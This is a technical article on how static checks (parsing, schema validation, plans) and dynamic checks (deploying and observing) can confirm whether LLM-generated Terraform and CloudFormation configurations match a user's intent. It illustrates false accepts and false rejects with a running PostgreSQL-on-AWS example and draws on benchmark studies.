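# Checking LLM-generated infrastructure-as-code against user intent: static and dynamic validation and where each fails

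## Infrastructure-as-code and the steps from request to running system

Infrastructure-as-code (IaC) consists of text files that describe cloud resources, such as servers, databases and networks. A tool uses these files to create or change the resources. The older way is to click through a cloud provider's web console or type commands one at a time, which leaves the running system as the only full record of what exists. Teams can put IaC files under version control, review them, and reuse them to build the same infrastructure again. Below, "configuration" means the text in these files.

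*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well language models write IaC, describes Terraform as the most widely adopted IaC tool. Terraform's language is declarative. As its developer, HashiCorp, explains in *What is Terraform?*, the user describes the end state, and Terraform works out which operations are needed and in what order. CloudFormation, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), takes templates in JSON or YAML, two common formats for structured data. With the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), developers write a program in a language such as Python or TypeScript, and the kit turns it into a CloudFormation template. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) uses this process to test models' code without deploying it. Kubernetes, a system for running packaged applications across many machines, reads manifests, usually YAML files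 that state what should run and in how many copies.

Language-model agents now write these files on request, and an agent with a terminal and cloud credentials can also run them. The person who asked may never open the file. Many could not judge it if they did, because Terraform's language is unfamiliar to most developers, as Kon and colleagues point out. They therefore rely on whatever checks are run before the agent changes the cloud account to establish whether the file does what they wanted.

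### A database request and a configuration that meets it

One request serves as the example throughout:

> a PostgreSQL database on AWS that only our web servers can reach, with daily backups kept seven days, that survives the loss of one availability zone, behind a site that answers 95% of requests within 300 ms at 200 requests a second

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database. An availability zone is one or more data centres whose power and networking are separate from those of the other zones in the same region. The last clause is a performance target: of the 200 requests arriving each second, ten on average may take longer than 300 milliseconds. AWS offers ready-run databases through its Relational Database Service (RDS), and the central part of a correct Terraform configuration looks like this:

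```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
  identifier                = "site-db"
  engine                    = "postgres"
  instance_class            = "db.m7g.large"
  allocated_storage         = 100
  username                  = "siteadmin"
  password                  = var.db_password
  db_subnet_group_name      = aws_db_subnet_group.private.name
  vpc_security_group_ids    = [aws_security_group.db.id]
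  publicly_accessible       = false
  multi_az                  = true
  backup_retention_period   = 7
  final_snapshot_identifier = "site-db-final"
}
```

The first line opens a resource block, and the brace at the bottom closes it. A resource is one thing to create, here a database. Its type is `aws_db_instance`, and its local name is `main`. According to HashiCorp's *Resource Blocks*, the local name has no meaning outside the module (the set of files that contains it). Each line inside the block sets an attribute, or setting, of the resource. The `identifier` is the database's name in AWS.

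`engine` selects PostgreSQL, `instance_class` sets the machine size, and `allocated_storage` sets the disk size in gigabytes. The request does not determine either size, so both are guesses about how much capacity a site with 200 requests a second needs. Reading the file more closely will not show whether they are good guesses.

`username` and `password` define the administrator's account. The password comes from an input variable, `var.db_password`, so it doesn't appear in the file. However, HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS RDS instances*, which builds a similar database, warns that Terraform hides a variable marked as sensitive from its terminal output but still writes the password to its records in plain text.

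The next two lines contain references, expressions that take a value from another resource. `aws_db_subnet_group.private.name` refers to a group of private subnets (address ranges inside the customer's network), which must span at least two availability zones so that the standby copy can run in a second zone. `aws_security_group.db.id` refers to a security group, a set of network traffic rules. AWS assigns that identifier only when it creates the group, so the group has to be created first. Terraform infers this order from the reference, as HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* describes, so nobody needs to specify it.

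The security group implements the clause "only our web servers can reach it". According to AWS's *Controlling access with security groups*, network access to an RDS database is off by default, and each rule in the group allows access from one source, which can be a range of addresses or another security group. In the correct configuration, the group `db` has a single inbound rule, which opens port 5432, where PostgreSQL listens, to the web servers' own security group. The rule admits every machine in that group, including any added later, so whether "only our web servers" holds depends on which machines belong to it. Membership depends on other parts of the configuration and on what already exists in the account. Setting `publicly_accessible = false` also keeps the database from getting a public internet address. HashiCorp sets it to true in its tutorial for convenience and tells readers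 to keep the default of false in production.

With `multi_az = true`, RDS maintains a standby copy in a different availability zone and copies every write to it synchronously, so that the standby can take over if the first zone fails. AWS's *Multi-AZ DB instance deployments for Amazon RDS* lists increased write and commit latency as a possible effect, so the line that serves the survival clause may make the 300-millisecond clause slightly harder to meet. The standby does not serve reads, so it cannot relieve the load on the primary.

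`backup_retention_period = 7` keeps automated backups for seven days. The permitted range is 0 to 35, and 0 turns them off. The number is worth writing out even if it matches the default, because the default depends on how the database is created. It is seven days for a database created in the web console and one day for a database created through the AWS API, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*. No line specifies daily backups because RDS already takes automated backups every day. The final attribute names a last snapshot for RDS to take if anyone deletes the database. Without that snapshot, deletion can remove every backup, because automated backups are deleted with the database unless its owner chooses to retain them (AWS, *Introduction to backups*).

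These attribute names come from a provider, not from Terraform itself. A provider is a plug-in that connects Terraform to one platform through that platform's API. Each provider has a machine-readable schema that lists the resource types it supports and the attributes of each type, including what kind of value each attribute takes and whether it is required. For example, the AWS provider's schema restricts `multi_az` to true or false.

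### From the request to behaviour under use

Between the sentence a person types and a site that answers its visitors lie several steps, and something can go wrong at each.

| Stage | In the database example | Checks that look here |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The sentence about the PostgreSQL database | None; it is what the other stages have to match |
| Configuration | The block above, plus networks, web servers and security groups | Static |
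| Plan | An entry to create `aws_db_instance.main` with its settings | Static |
| Created resources | A running database and its standby in a second zone | Dynamic |
| Behaviour under use | Response times at 200 requests a second; what happens when a zone fails | Dynamic |

The agent first turns the request into a configuration. It does much of the interpretation at this step, because a request this short leaves a lot unspecified.

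Terraform takes the second approach. Its `plan` command reads the current state of any existing resources, compares it with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete to make the two match. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* states that the command does not carry out these changes. If someone alters the cloud account after the plan is made, the effect may differ from the preview, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again before applying it "to make sure that it still matches your intent".

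To make the comparison, Terraform uses a record of what it built earlier, called the state. HashiCorp's *State* defines its main purpose as storing the bindings between resources in the configuration and objects in the remote system. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the block `resource "aws_instance" "foo"` corresponds to a server with the ID `i-abcd1234`. If a block is removed from the configuration while its entry remains in the state, Terraform plans to destroy the real object. An agent that removes a database block to tidy a file has therefore requested the database's deletion, which appears in the plan but not in the new file.

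The `apply` command then carries out the plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, running it without a saved plan computes a new one and prompts for approval, unless the caller passes `-auto-approve`. For years a person read the preview and answered that prompt, but an agent can also answer it or turn it off. Some of the changes are irreversible, and Terraform includes the words "There is no undo" in its confirmation prompt for a full teardown.

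In HashiCorp's database tutorial, applying the configuration creates 14 resources, and the database alone takes 4 minutes and 28 seconds. The tutorial also shows that an apply can succeed before the resource has changed. The reader raises the database's storage from 5 to 10 gigabytes and applies the change, and Terraform prints "Apply complete!" with one resource changed. A new plan then lists the same change again, because AWS by default waits until the next maintenance window to make modifications that could degrade service. The plan is empty only after the reader adds `apply_immediately = true` and applies again.

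Even when every resource exists with the right settings, the running system can behave differently from what those settings specify. RDS may occasionally skip an automated backup if the database is under heavy load when the backup should start, according to AWS's *Managing automated backups*. The harm is slight, because point-in-time recovery still works and RDS tries again in the next window, but a user who meant "daily" literally did not get a backup that day. No attribute of `aws_db_instance` can specify the performance requirement, "95% within 300 ms". Whether the system meets it depends on the machine size, the application's queries, the web servers, the latency that the standby adds and the traffic.

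A static check reads the configuration or its plan without creating resources. It can finish in seconds and costs almost nothing, and it can confirm that `backup_retention_period` is 7 or that the security rule names the web group. A dynamic check deploys the configuration and observes the result. HashiCorp's tutorial ends with a simple one, in which the reader logs in to the new database with a PostgreSQL client and lists its contents. For the example request, a tester would try the same login from a web server, where it should succeed, and from a machine outside the web group, where it should fail. Kon and colleagues built their benchmark on static checks partly because even simple deployments may take minutes to hours. They add that a successful deployment doesn't show that the user got what they intended. This is true of deployment alone, because AWS will create a single-zone database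 even if the user wanted a resilient one, so a dynamic check also has to observe something the user requested.

### How a check can be wrong, and what pass@1 counts

A false accept occurs when a check passes a configuration that does not meet the user's intent. Research papers often call this a "false positive". A check that only confirms that the plan contains a PostgreSQL database will accept the configuration above, but also any other PostgreSQL database, regardless of who can reach it.

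A false reject is the opposite error, in which a check fails a configuration that meets the intent. Suppose a rule requires an `aws_db_instance` with `multi_az` set to true. An agent could instead satisfy the whole request with an AWS database cluster that has one writing instance and two readable standbys. The rule would reject it because a cluster is a different resource type.

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with its first answer. Because a model's answers vary, evaluators often draw several per task and average the results. Kon and colleagues drew 20 answers for each of their 458 problems. If *c* of *n* answers to a problem pass, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen answers passes is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For *k* = 1 this reduces to *c*/*n*.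 A problem with 5 passing answers out of 20 therefore scores 25% on pass@1 and about 45% on pass@2. The best model in their 2024 tests, GPT-4, reached a pass@1 of 19.36%, though that result is now out of date.

"Solves" in that definition means "passes the benchmark's check", so errors in the check distort the score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers meet the intent. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers and wrongly accepts 20% of the wrong ones, it passes 360 right and 120 wrong answers. The benchmark score is then 48% instead of the true 40%, and a quarter of the configurations that passed are wrong.

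## What it means for a configuration to match a request

False accepts and false rejects are errors relative to the user's intent, so counting them requires defining when a configuration meets that intent. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer is too strict, because it would reject the database cluster, which also satisfies the example request, and many variants with different names, address ranges and machine sizes.

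In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead define correctness as membership in a set. Let *T* be the set of all programs in the language, and *U* the subset that would satisfy the user. A program *p* is correct if and only if *p* ∈ *U*. They study Ansible, which sets up software on existing machines, but the definition does not depend on the tool. An infrastructure configuration likewise matches a request if and only if the requester would accept it knowing what it would do. Without that knowledge, a requester who cannot read the file might approve a wrong one that looked plausible.

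*U* usually has many members, including some that do more than necessary. Councilman and colleagues give the example of a program that installs the version-control tool git before copying a repository, on a machine that already has git. The extra step is harmless there, but on a machine without git, only the program with that step works. Membership in *U* therefore depends on the starting state as well as on the program's text. Likewise, whether the database's security rule matches the request depends on which machines are in the web servers' group. *U* can also be empty. If the request had set a monthly budget too small to pay for a standby, no configuration would match, and the agent should report this.

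*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) makes the simpler assumption that each request has one hidden target configuration. It ignores differences in naming but treats architecturally distinct designs as different interpretations. So if the target contains a database instance, a cluster counts as a departure, even if the user would be happy with either. Having one target makes scoring easier, but a set of acceptable configurations is the better definition for judging a single file.

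### Intent, request and specification

The intent is what the user has in mind. The request is the sentence the user typed, and it usually conveys only part of the intent. An intent specification is a machine-readable set of rules that a person or a model writes from the request. One rule for the database might be that `backup_retention_period` equals 7. The configurations that satisfy all the rules form the set *S*.

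An automatic check can determine at most whether a configuration is in *S*. It cannot test membership of *U*, which only the user knows, or test the file directly against the words of the request, because those words have no formal meaning for a program to evaluate. This also applies to load tests, since somebody must first decide which page to request, from where and for how long. A language model acting as judge reads the request, but its verdict still rests on criteria derived from the words, whether or not it writes those criteria down.

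A configuration in *S* but not in *U* is a false accept, and one in *U* but not in *S* is a false reject. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones.

Completeness is easy to misjudge. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result. An infrastructure rule can have the same flaw, such as one that requires every inbound entry in the database's security group to name the web servers' group as its source. A group with no inbound entries passes, but even the web servers can't reach the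 database.

Councilman and colleagues expect a good specification to be looser than the intent, so that *S* contains all of *U*. This eliminates false rejects and leaves only the question of whether the user likes the choices a program made where the specification set no requirement. For instance, a request to create a file at some path leaves open who owns the file and who may read it. The specifications Kon and colleagues wrote for IaC-Eval can both reject valid configurations and accept wrong ones. They count anything outside the specification as incorrect, so a valid design that the expert did not foresee fails. They also leave some parts unchecked. Where a task needs an access role, for example, the rules confirm that the role exists and that its policy is not empty, but not what the policy permits.

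Lahiri and Councilman et al. both conclude that only the user can confirm a specification. Councilman et al. therefore designed a specification language close to English, so that users without programming knowledge can read what a program must do. On 21 Ansible tasks, their verifier confirmed correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. They accepted any program that satisfied the specification, without asking a user about the choices the specification left open. The figures therefore measure how well the verifier works once it has a specification, which is an easier problem than confirming that the specification matches the user's intent.

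### Which evidence could settle a requirement

A request mixes requirements of different kinds, and evidence that settles one kind may be worthless for another.

| Kind of requirement | In the database request | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "a PostgreSQL database on AWS" | An entry in the plan, or the database itself in the account |
| Value | backups "kept seven days" | The attribute's final value, after Terraform has filled in any variables |
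| Relation | "behind a site" | References that connect the web servers, the network and the database; a successful login from a web server |
| Prohibition | "only our web servers can reach" it | Every rule and route that could admit traffic, including those already in the account |
| Behaviour | 95% of requests within 300 ms at 200 a second | Response times measured under that load |
| Response to a rare event | "survives the loss of one availability zone" | A provoked failure, or an argument from how the provider's standby works |

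A matching configuration must contain every resource the user's goal requires, but models sometimes leave some out. In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), an analysis of errors in generated Terraform, missing elements account for 28.6% of the intent errors, and these include entire missing resources.

A single clause can contain two requirements. "Only our web servers can reach" the database means that the web servers can connect and that nothing else can. One successful login from a web server demonstrates the first requirement. One successful login from any other machine disproves the second, but failed logins can't prove it, because an untested machine might still get through. A proof has to cover every possible path. A request to attach the database to a particular network would be a relation and much easier to check, since a single reference in the plan may be enough.

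Checking behaviour is different again because the evidence is statistical. A one-minute test at 200 requests a second produces 12,000 response times, of which up to 600 are allowed to exceed 300 milliseconds. The result applies only to that traffic on that day. Ordinary operation gives almost no evidence about how a system would handle the loss of a zone, so a single-zone database and a resilient one can look identical for years.

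Existing classifications of IaC requirements cover only the upper part of the table, which lists what a configuration states outright (existence, relation and value). Kon and colleagues' specifications contain rules about valid resources (including their number and dependencies), optional attributes and required attributes. Yang and colleagues divide ambiguity into resources, topology and attributes. To cover the rest of the table, a specification has to substitute something the file does state, such as `multi_az = true` for "survives the loss of one availability zone". Kon and colleagues do this when they treat daily backups as equivalent to the presence of an attribute that sets a preferred backup time. Such a check is reliable only to the extent that the attribute produces the behaviour.

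### Requests with more than one reading

Kon and colleagues give "Create an AWS database" as one example of a request and count nearly a dozen ways to fulfil it. These include RDS, which uses relational tables, and DynamoDB, which stores items by key. They have a human expert encode a range of acceptable configurations. This makes the benchmark workable, but the range reflects the expert's judgement of what a user might want.

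Real requests are probably vaguer than benchmark prompts. Yang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 300 IaC-Eval tasks the way a person with a goal might phrase them. For example, a prompt about a weighted routing policy across two database replicas became a complaint that the database was slow for users in other regions. Three experts rated 100 samples on scales from 0 to 1. The originals scored 0.25 for naturalness and 0.24 for ambiguity, while the rewritten versions scored 0.78 and 0.89.

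The running example is more precise than that, but "survives" could still mean either that no data is lost or that visitors notice nothing. A standby meets the first requirement, but it briefly interrupts connections when it takes over.

An instruction to add a rule can be clear about the rule itself but leave its position among existing rules ambiguous. *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) studies additions to two kinds of rule list on network routers. Access control lists determine which traffic may pass, and route maps determine which routes a router accepts or announces. In both, the first matching rule determines the outcome, so a new rule's effect depends on where it goes.

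In Clarify, the user describes one new rule in plain English without mentioning the existing list of rules. GPT-4 writes the rule and, separately, a short specification of it, which the user checks by eye. Batfish, a program that analyses network configurations, then tests the rule against the specification, and GPT-4 rewrites the rule if it fails. Once the rule passes, a component called the disambiguator compares possible positions for it in the list, finds an input whose outcome depends on the position, and shows the user the two outcomes.

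In one example, an existing route map denies every route originating from network number 32, denies routes to certain address ranges, and permits routes with a particular preference value. The user asks for a new rule that permits routes to addresses under 100.0.0.0/16 with the tag 300:3 and sets their metric (a number that helps routers choose between paths) to 55. If a route matches the new rule but originates from network 32, the router permits it with metric 55 when the new rule comes first and denies it when the new rule comes last. The request supports both readings, so even a better model could not deduce the right one from the wording.

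In general, the disambiguator finds where to insert the new rule by binary search. The first rule in the list that matches an input handles it. After the insertion, every input must go either to the same rule as before or, if the new rule matches it, to the new rule. Suppose the new rule matches both *r* and *r*′, but the user wants it to handle only *r*′. Then the existing rule that handles *r* must come before the one that handles *r*′, and the new rule belongs between them. The disambiguator collects the existing rules that overlap with the new one, asks the user about the middle one, discards half the possible positions and repeats. With 100 overlapping rules, seven questions are enough.

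Overlaps are common. In a large cloud provider's network, Mondal and colleagues found at least one overlap in 69 of 237 access control lists, and more than 20 in 48 of them. They also found overlaps in 140 of the network's 800 route maps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access control lists had conflicting rules. Excluding cases where one rule's scope lies entirely within the other's, such as a list that permits one machine and then denies everything else, the share was about 18.6%. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also lists rule overlaps and priority conflicts as the usual sources of ambiguity.

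Mondal and colleagues tested Clarify by building the configurations of three routers in a made-up network from scratch. The 14 route maps took 33 model calls and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, so all 17 questions came from ambiguity rather than model error. They call the work a toy demonstration. The prototype compares only the top and bottom of a list and cannot change or delete existing rules, and no working network operators took part. The search can also miss a solution that exists when several rules are added one after another.

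This problem affects AWS's network access control lists, which are numbered lists of allow and deny rules, but not the security group in the database example, because its rules only allow traffic and their order does not matter.

An agent can ask which reading of a request the user meant only if it has noticed more than one. Yang and colleagues have a model draft several candidate configurations, compare them, and ask a yes-or-no question about the difference that splits them most evenly. With Claude Opus 4.6 and five questions, the resulting configuration reached 64.7% structural similarity to the hidden target configuration, compared with 57.7% for the best alternative way of choosing questions. A language model that could see the target answered the questions, so answers from real people might help less.

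The method relies on candidates disagreeing. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that assumption on Python problems with three models and found that it often fails. Models gave the same wrong program every time on about 11% of the tasks in the MBPP benchmark and 32% of those in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, but the rate rose to over 50% on versions of the MBPP tasks with deliberately vaguer descriptions.

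More samples do not solve this. If *k* ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε) answers all agree, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next one differs is at most ε. Twenty-nine matching answers thus give 95% confidence that no more than a tenth of further answers would differ, but they don't show whether the shared reading is the user's. Councilman and colleagues saw models agree on the wrong reading of a request to copy a file from one path to another. In Ansible this can mean copying within the remote machine, to it, or from it. They meant copying within the remote machine, but all six models they tried wrote only code that copied to it.

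Asking users about concrete outcomes seems to work well. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, which asks users to approve or reject example results on which candidate programs differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about generated code from 40% to 84%. Clarify's questions have the same form, and an agent could ask the database's owner whether a one-minute interruption would be acceptable, without mentioning `multi_az`.

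### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The example request does not mention encryption or cost. Under the definition, an unstated requirement is part of the intent if a requester who understood the consequences would refuse a configuration that breaks it. This can include laws or employer rules that the requester has never heard of, but it does not include every good practice.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance company Vanta, illustrates the distinction with a Terraform module for an RDS database. Three Claude models each wrote the module once from a prompt that did not mention security. Two met 77% of the items on Vanta's checklist, and the newest, Opus 5, met 88%. When the prompt included one more sentence, which called the data sensitive and named SOC 2 (an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data), all three met every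 item. Because each model answered each prompt only once, small differences between the models mean little.

The models included encrypted storage, backup retention and deletion protection without being asked, but all three left out a customer-managed encryption key, mandatory encryption of connections, and logins through AWS's identity service. A bank would probably reject a database without these, while the owner of a hobby site would probably accept it. The same file can therefore match one person's request and not another's, even if both typed identical words. The checklist can't settle whether a file matches, because SOC 2 sets objectives without prescribing technical measures, and the items are Vanta's interpretation.

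Cost is harder because it has no natural threshold. An agent could replace the `db.m7g.large` in the example with a machine that has 32 times as many processors and still satisfy every stated clause, with more margin on the response-time target. Most users would reject the bill, but few could say in advance how much would be too much. *U* therefore has no sharp boundary on cost, and any cost limit in a specification is somebody's estimate.

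Models meet many requirements that a prompt leaves out, but not dependably. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks unrelated to infrastructure, such as travel advice, and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. When a new model version was released, omitted requirements were also almost twice as likely as stated ones to show a drop of more than 20% in how often they were met. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a user who relies on a model's default still gets no notice when it changes.

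To measure whether a model writes secure configurations without being asked, researchers need a list of what users would have wanted, and they often take it from a security scanner. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compares prompts without security wording, prompts with general guidance, and prompts that name individual scanner rules and so state the requirements explicitly.

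### Two hard cases

A configuration can follow the wording of a request and still defeat its purpose. In Vanta's study, Claude Opus 5 wrote a module that takes a final snapshot when someone deletes a production database, but skips it in any other environment. The environment defaults to "dev". Suppose an agent returned this module for the example request, with daily backups and seven-day retention, and the user applied it with the defaults. The configuration would meet every backup requirement in the request. Yet without a final snapshot, deleting the database could remove the data and every backup at once.

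The owner of a live site wants backups to recover data and would reject this file if they knew what it does, so it does not match their request. A developer who wanted a disposable test copy might prefer it, because it leaves nothing behind to pay for. Vanta's pattern-based scorer passed the module because the file sets the harmful value through a condition and never states it literally.

A configuration can depart from the wording of a request and still serve its purpose. Another module in the study sets backup retention through a variable, with a default of 30 days and a minimum of 7. The scorer rejected it for lacking a literal number, but this was a false reject because Vanta's checklist required only adequate retention. The example request is stricter because it specifies 7 days, while the module defaults to 30.

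Suppose a user asks for seven days of backups and the generated configuration keeps thirty. If the user wants to be able to restore any day of the past week, the configuration matches, though it uses somewhat more storage, and a rule that requires exactly 7 produces a false reject. But the user may have said seven because a privacy policy requires customer data to be deleted after a week. Then thirty days is a violation, and a rule that accepts 7 or more produces a false accept. The right rule depends on the user's reason, which isn't in the request. The agent should ask for it if it can, and otherwise write 7, which is acceptable in both cases.

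## Syntax, schema and plan checks

Syntax, schema and plan checks take the least effort to run. They test whether a tool can read the configuration, whether the resources and attributes in it exist, and whether the tool can determine what to create. It makes sense to run these checks first, because a file that fails them usually can't build anything. They don't compare the configuration with the user's request, so a file that passes may still build the wrong thing.

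### What each check reads

A parser uses only the file's text and the language's grammar to identify blocks, attributes and expressions. It reports an error if, for example, a database block has no closing brace. It doesn't check whether resource names or attribute values are valid, so a file that declares an `aws_databse` with `backups = "lots"` parses successfully.

`terraform validate` also checks the configuration against the provider's schema, so `terraform init` must first install the provider plug-ins in the working directory. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it checks that the configuration is syntactically valid and internally consistent, regardless of variable values or what already exists in the account. This includes checking attribute names and value types. It would reject `multi_az = "yes"`, or a reference to a security group that no file declares. The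 plug-in can also apply its own rules, such as one against setting two conflicting attributes. But if the schema defines an attribute only as text, the command accepts any text.

`terraform plan` includes the same validation, then configures the provider, reads remote data and calls the provider to predict each change. Terraform does none of these last three steps before the plan stage, according to HashiCorp's *RPCs and framework functionality*, which lists the calls Terraform makes to a provider at each stage.

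The differences show up when the example configuration contains a mistake:

| Fault in the database configuration | Parser | `terraform validate` | `terraform plan` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brace missing | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `backup_retention_days = 7`, an attribute that does not exist | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| No value for `var.db_password` in an automated run | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
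| `instance_class = "db.m7g.enormous"`, a size AWS does not sell | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `backup_retention_period = 1` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

AWS would reject the made-up machine size during apply, but it would create the database with one day of backups because one day is within the permitted range. If the user asked for seven days, this is a false accept. A more detailed schema would not prevent it, since other users have good reasons to choose one day. The plan shows the backup period, so a person who compares it with the request can spot the mistake.

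Terraform may also need credentials at the planning stage. It has to configure the AWS provider and read every object recorded in its state, along with anything the configuration looks up, such as an existing network. A new configuration has no recorded objects, but its lookups still need an account to read from. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that wrong credentials, besides stopping the plan, can make Terraform treat all managed objects as deleted. The plan would then propose creating them all again. The option `-refresh=false` saves time by not reading recorded objects, but HashiCorp notes that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. Since planning only reads, the account's owner can give the agent credentials that don't allow it to create anything.

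`terraform plan` can succeed even when the plan would delete the production database. With the `-detailed-exitcode` option, a script can tell an empty plan from one with changes, but a plan that creates resources and a plan that deletes them still return the same exit code.

For CloudFormation templates, the nearest equivalent to `terraform validate` is cfn-lint. According to AWS, it checks templates against the schemas of CloudFormation's resource providers, and also checks for permitted values and good practice. For version 1, AWS extended those schemas with data from its pricing service and from botocore, the library its command-line tool is built on. cfn-lint does not compare the template with what exists in the account.

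Templates can also compute values through nested functions and conditions, which a linter can't always resolve. AWS calls its validation of such values "best effort" and promises that cfn-lint will not fail a template because it can't interpret one. This avoids some false rejects but allows false accepts. For example, cfn-lint may flag a bad value written out directly but miss the same value when it is assembled from a mapping and a condition.

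### Values that stay unknown until apply

Some values do not exist when Terraform makes the plan. AWS assigns the security group's identifier when it creates the group, so `vpc_security_group_ids` in the database's plan holds a placeholder, which Terraform prints as "known after apply". HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* requires a provider to mark a value as unknown if the remote system will decide it, or if it derives from another resource's unknown value. An attribute left out of the configuration can also be unknown in the plan if the schema lets the provider choose its value. If an agent omits the backup line, the plan may therefore contain no retention period to check.

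HashiCorp advises providers not to report errors about unknown values, because Terraform reruns their validation rules later, when it has the full configuration. A provider developer asked about this in a HashiCorp forum thread, *No way to validate an unknown attribute value?*, after finding a password unknown when their rule for it ran. The reply was that Terraform would rerun the rule with the real value before acting on that resource. The apply is already under way by then, so if another resource generates a database's password, Terraform will have created that resource, and perhaps a network and some servers, before the rule can reject the database.

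Values known at plan time are much more reliable. The provider must deliver exactly the planned value or return an error, although HashiCorp exempts providers built on its original development kit from some of the enforcement. A plan that contains `backup_retention_period = 7` is good evidence of what Terraform will request from AWS.

A saved plan file contains the full configuration as well as the planned values, so a program can follow the reference from the database to the group `db` even when the group's identifier is unknown. Like Terraform's state, the file holds passwords in clear text, so sending it to an outside service for checking also sends the passwords.

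### Provider rules that the schema leaves out

The private subnets in the example must span two availability zones. If an agent puts both in one zone, each resource is valid by itself and Terraform can plan all of them, but AWS rejects the subnet group during apply. Terraform's validation call gives a provider the configuration of only one resource at a time, so the provider has no obvious way to check a rule about several resources there.

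*Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon et al., 2024) describes Zodiac, a tool that discovers such rules for Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Zodiac has 84 rule templates, such as "if A connects to B, then this attribute is the same in both". It fills them with resource types and attributes from about 6,000 usable Terraform projects, which came from an initial set of 26,000 GitHub repositories. One resulting rule is that a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region.

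Many of the patterns found this way are coincidences, so Zodiac filters them with two statistics. For a candidate rule "if X, then Y":

- confidence = P(Y | X), the share of cases with X that also have Y
- lift = P(Y | X) / P(Y), which compares that share with how common Y is in general

Suppose 98% of spot machines (discounted machines that the provider can take back) specify an eviction policy, but only 7% of all machines do. The confidence is 0.98 and the lift is 14. If 98% of all machines specified one, the confidence would be the same, but the lift would be 1 because spot machines would be no more likely than machines overall to specify a policy. Zodiac found about 9,800 candidates, and the filters removed about 5,600. GPT-4 helped fill in limits that rarely appear in public projects, such as how many network cards each size of machine supports.

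Zodiac then tests the remaining candidate rules in Azure. For each one, it takes a project that obeys the rule, strips it down to the smallest version that will deploy, and makes a second version that breaks the rule. If the first version deploys and the second fails, Zodiac accepts the rule.

The altered version must break only one rule, because otherwise its failure doesn't show which rule caused it. For example, testing the rule that a network can have only one gateway requires adding a second gateway. Putting it in the same subnet would also break a separate rule of one gateway per subnet, so the test needs a new subnet whose address range doesn't overlap with the old one. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying many conditions at once, finds the smallest change that meets these requirements. Each test usually cost less than a dollar, and the validation phase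 took under three days.

Zodiac produced 539 rules for 52 resource types. Qiu and colleagues later found 29 to be wrong, 17 by deploying counterexamples and 12 by checking every rule against the documentation, which left 510. One of the wrong rules required certain virtual machines to name a source image. These machines can also start from an existing disk, but so few public projects do this that Zodiac's data contained no examples.

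Terraform's own validation checks very few of these rules. Qiu and colleagues ran `terraform validate` on about 500 configurations, each built to break a confirmed rule. It flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for generic syntax problems, and caught a real rule violation in only about 4% of all the configurations.

People also get these rules wrong. About 2% of the projects that Zodiac used for testing (85 projects) contained violations, as did four examples in the official documentation of Terraform's Azure provider. The provider's developers have since fixed the examples. One of them gave an application gateway a "Basic" public address, although Azure requires a "Standard" one. Changing only the address type would have broken another rule, because the address used dynamic allocation, which only Basic addresses allow. The allocation method had to change too, and an error message about the address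 type would not have mentioned that.

These rules cover only Azure as it was in 2024, and only patterns that fit the templates and occur in public code. A configuration that satisfies all 510 is more likely to deploy, but may still not be the infrastructure the user wanted.

### Right configurations that fail

A plan can also fail because of where it runs. Lambda, AWS's service for running code without a dedicated server, takes the code as a zip archive. A Terraform configuration often names the archive and has Terraform compute a fingerprint of its contents to detect code changes. If the archive is missing from the machine running the plan, Terraform can't compute the fingerprint and the plan stops.

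*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on 186 updated IaC-Eval tasks. Four Lambda tasks failed with every method that allowed only one attempt, because the test folder contained no code archive. This error is a false reject if the user has the archive on their own machine, but it is correct if the user asked the agent to package the code as well.

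Missing variable values are a more common cause of plan failures. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, from August 2026, collected 510 answers from each of seven models. Of the 413 plan failures across all models, 346 occurred because the configuration declared a variable and nobody supplied a value. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on `terraform validate`, at 85.3%, but only 73.1% of its valid answers could be planned. The share was 88.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 93.9% for CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model, although only 132 of CodeLlama's answers had passed validation.

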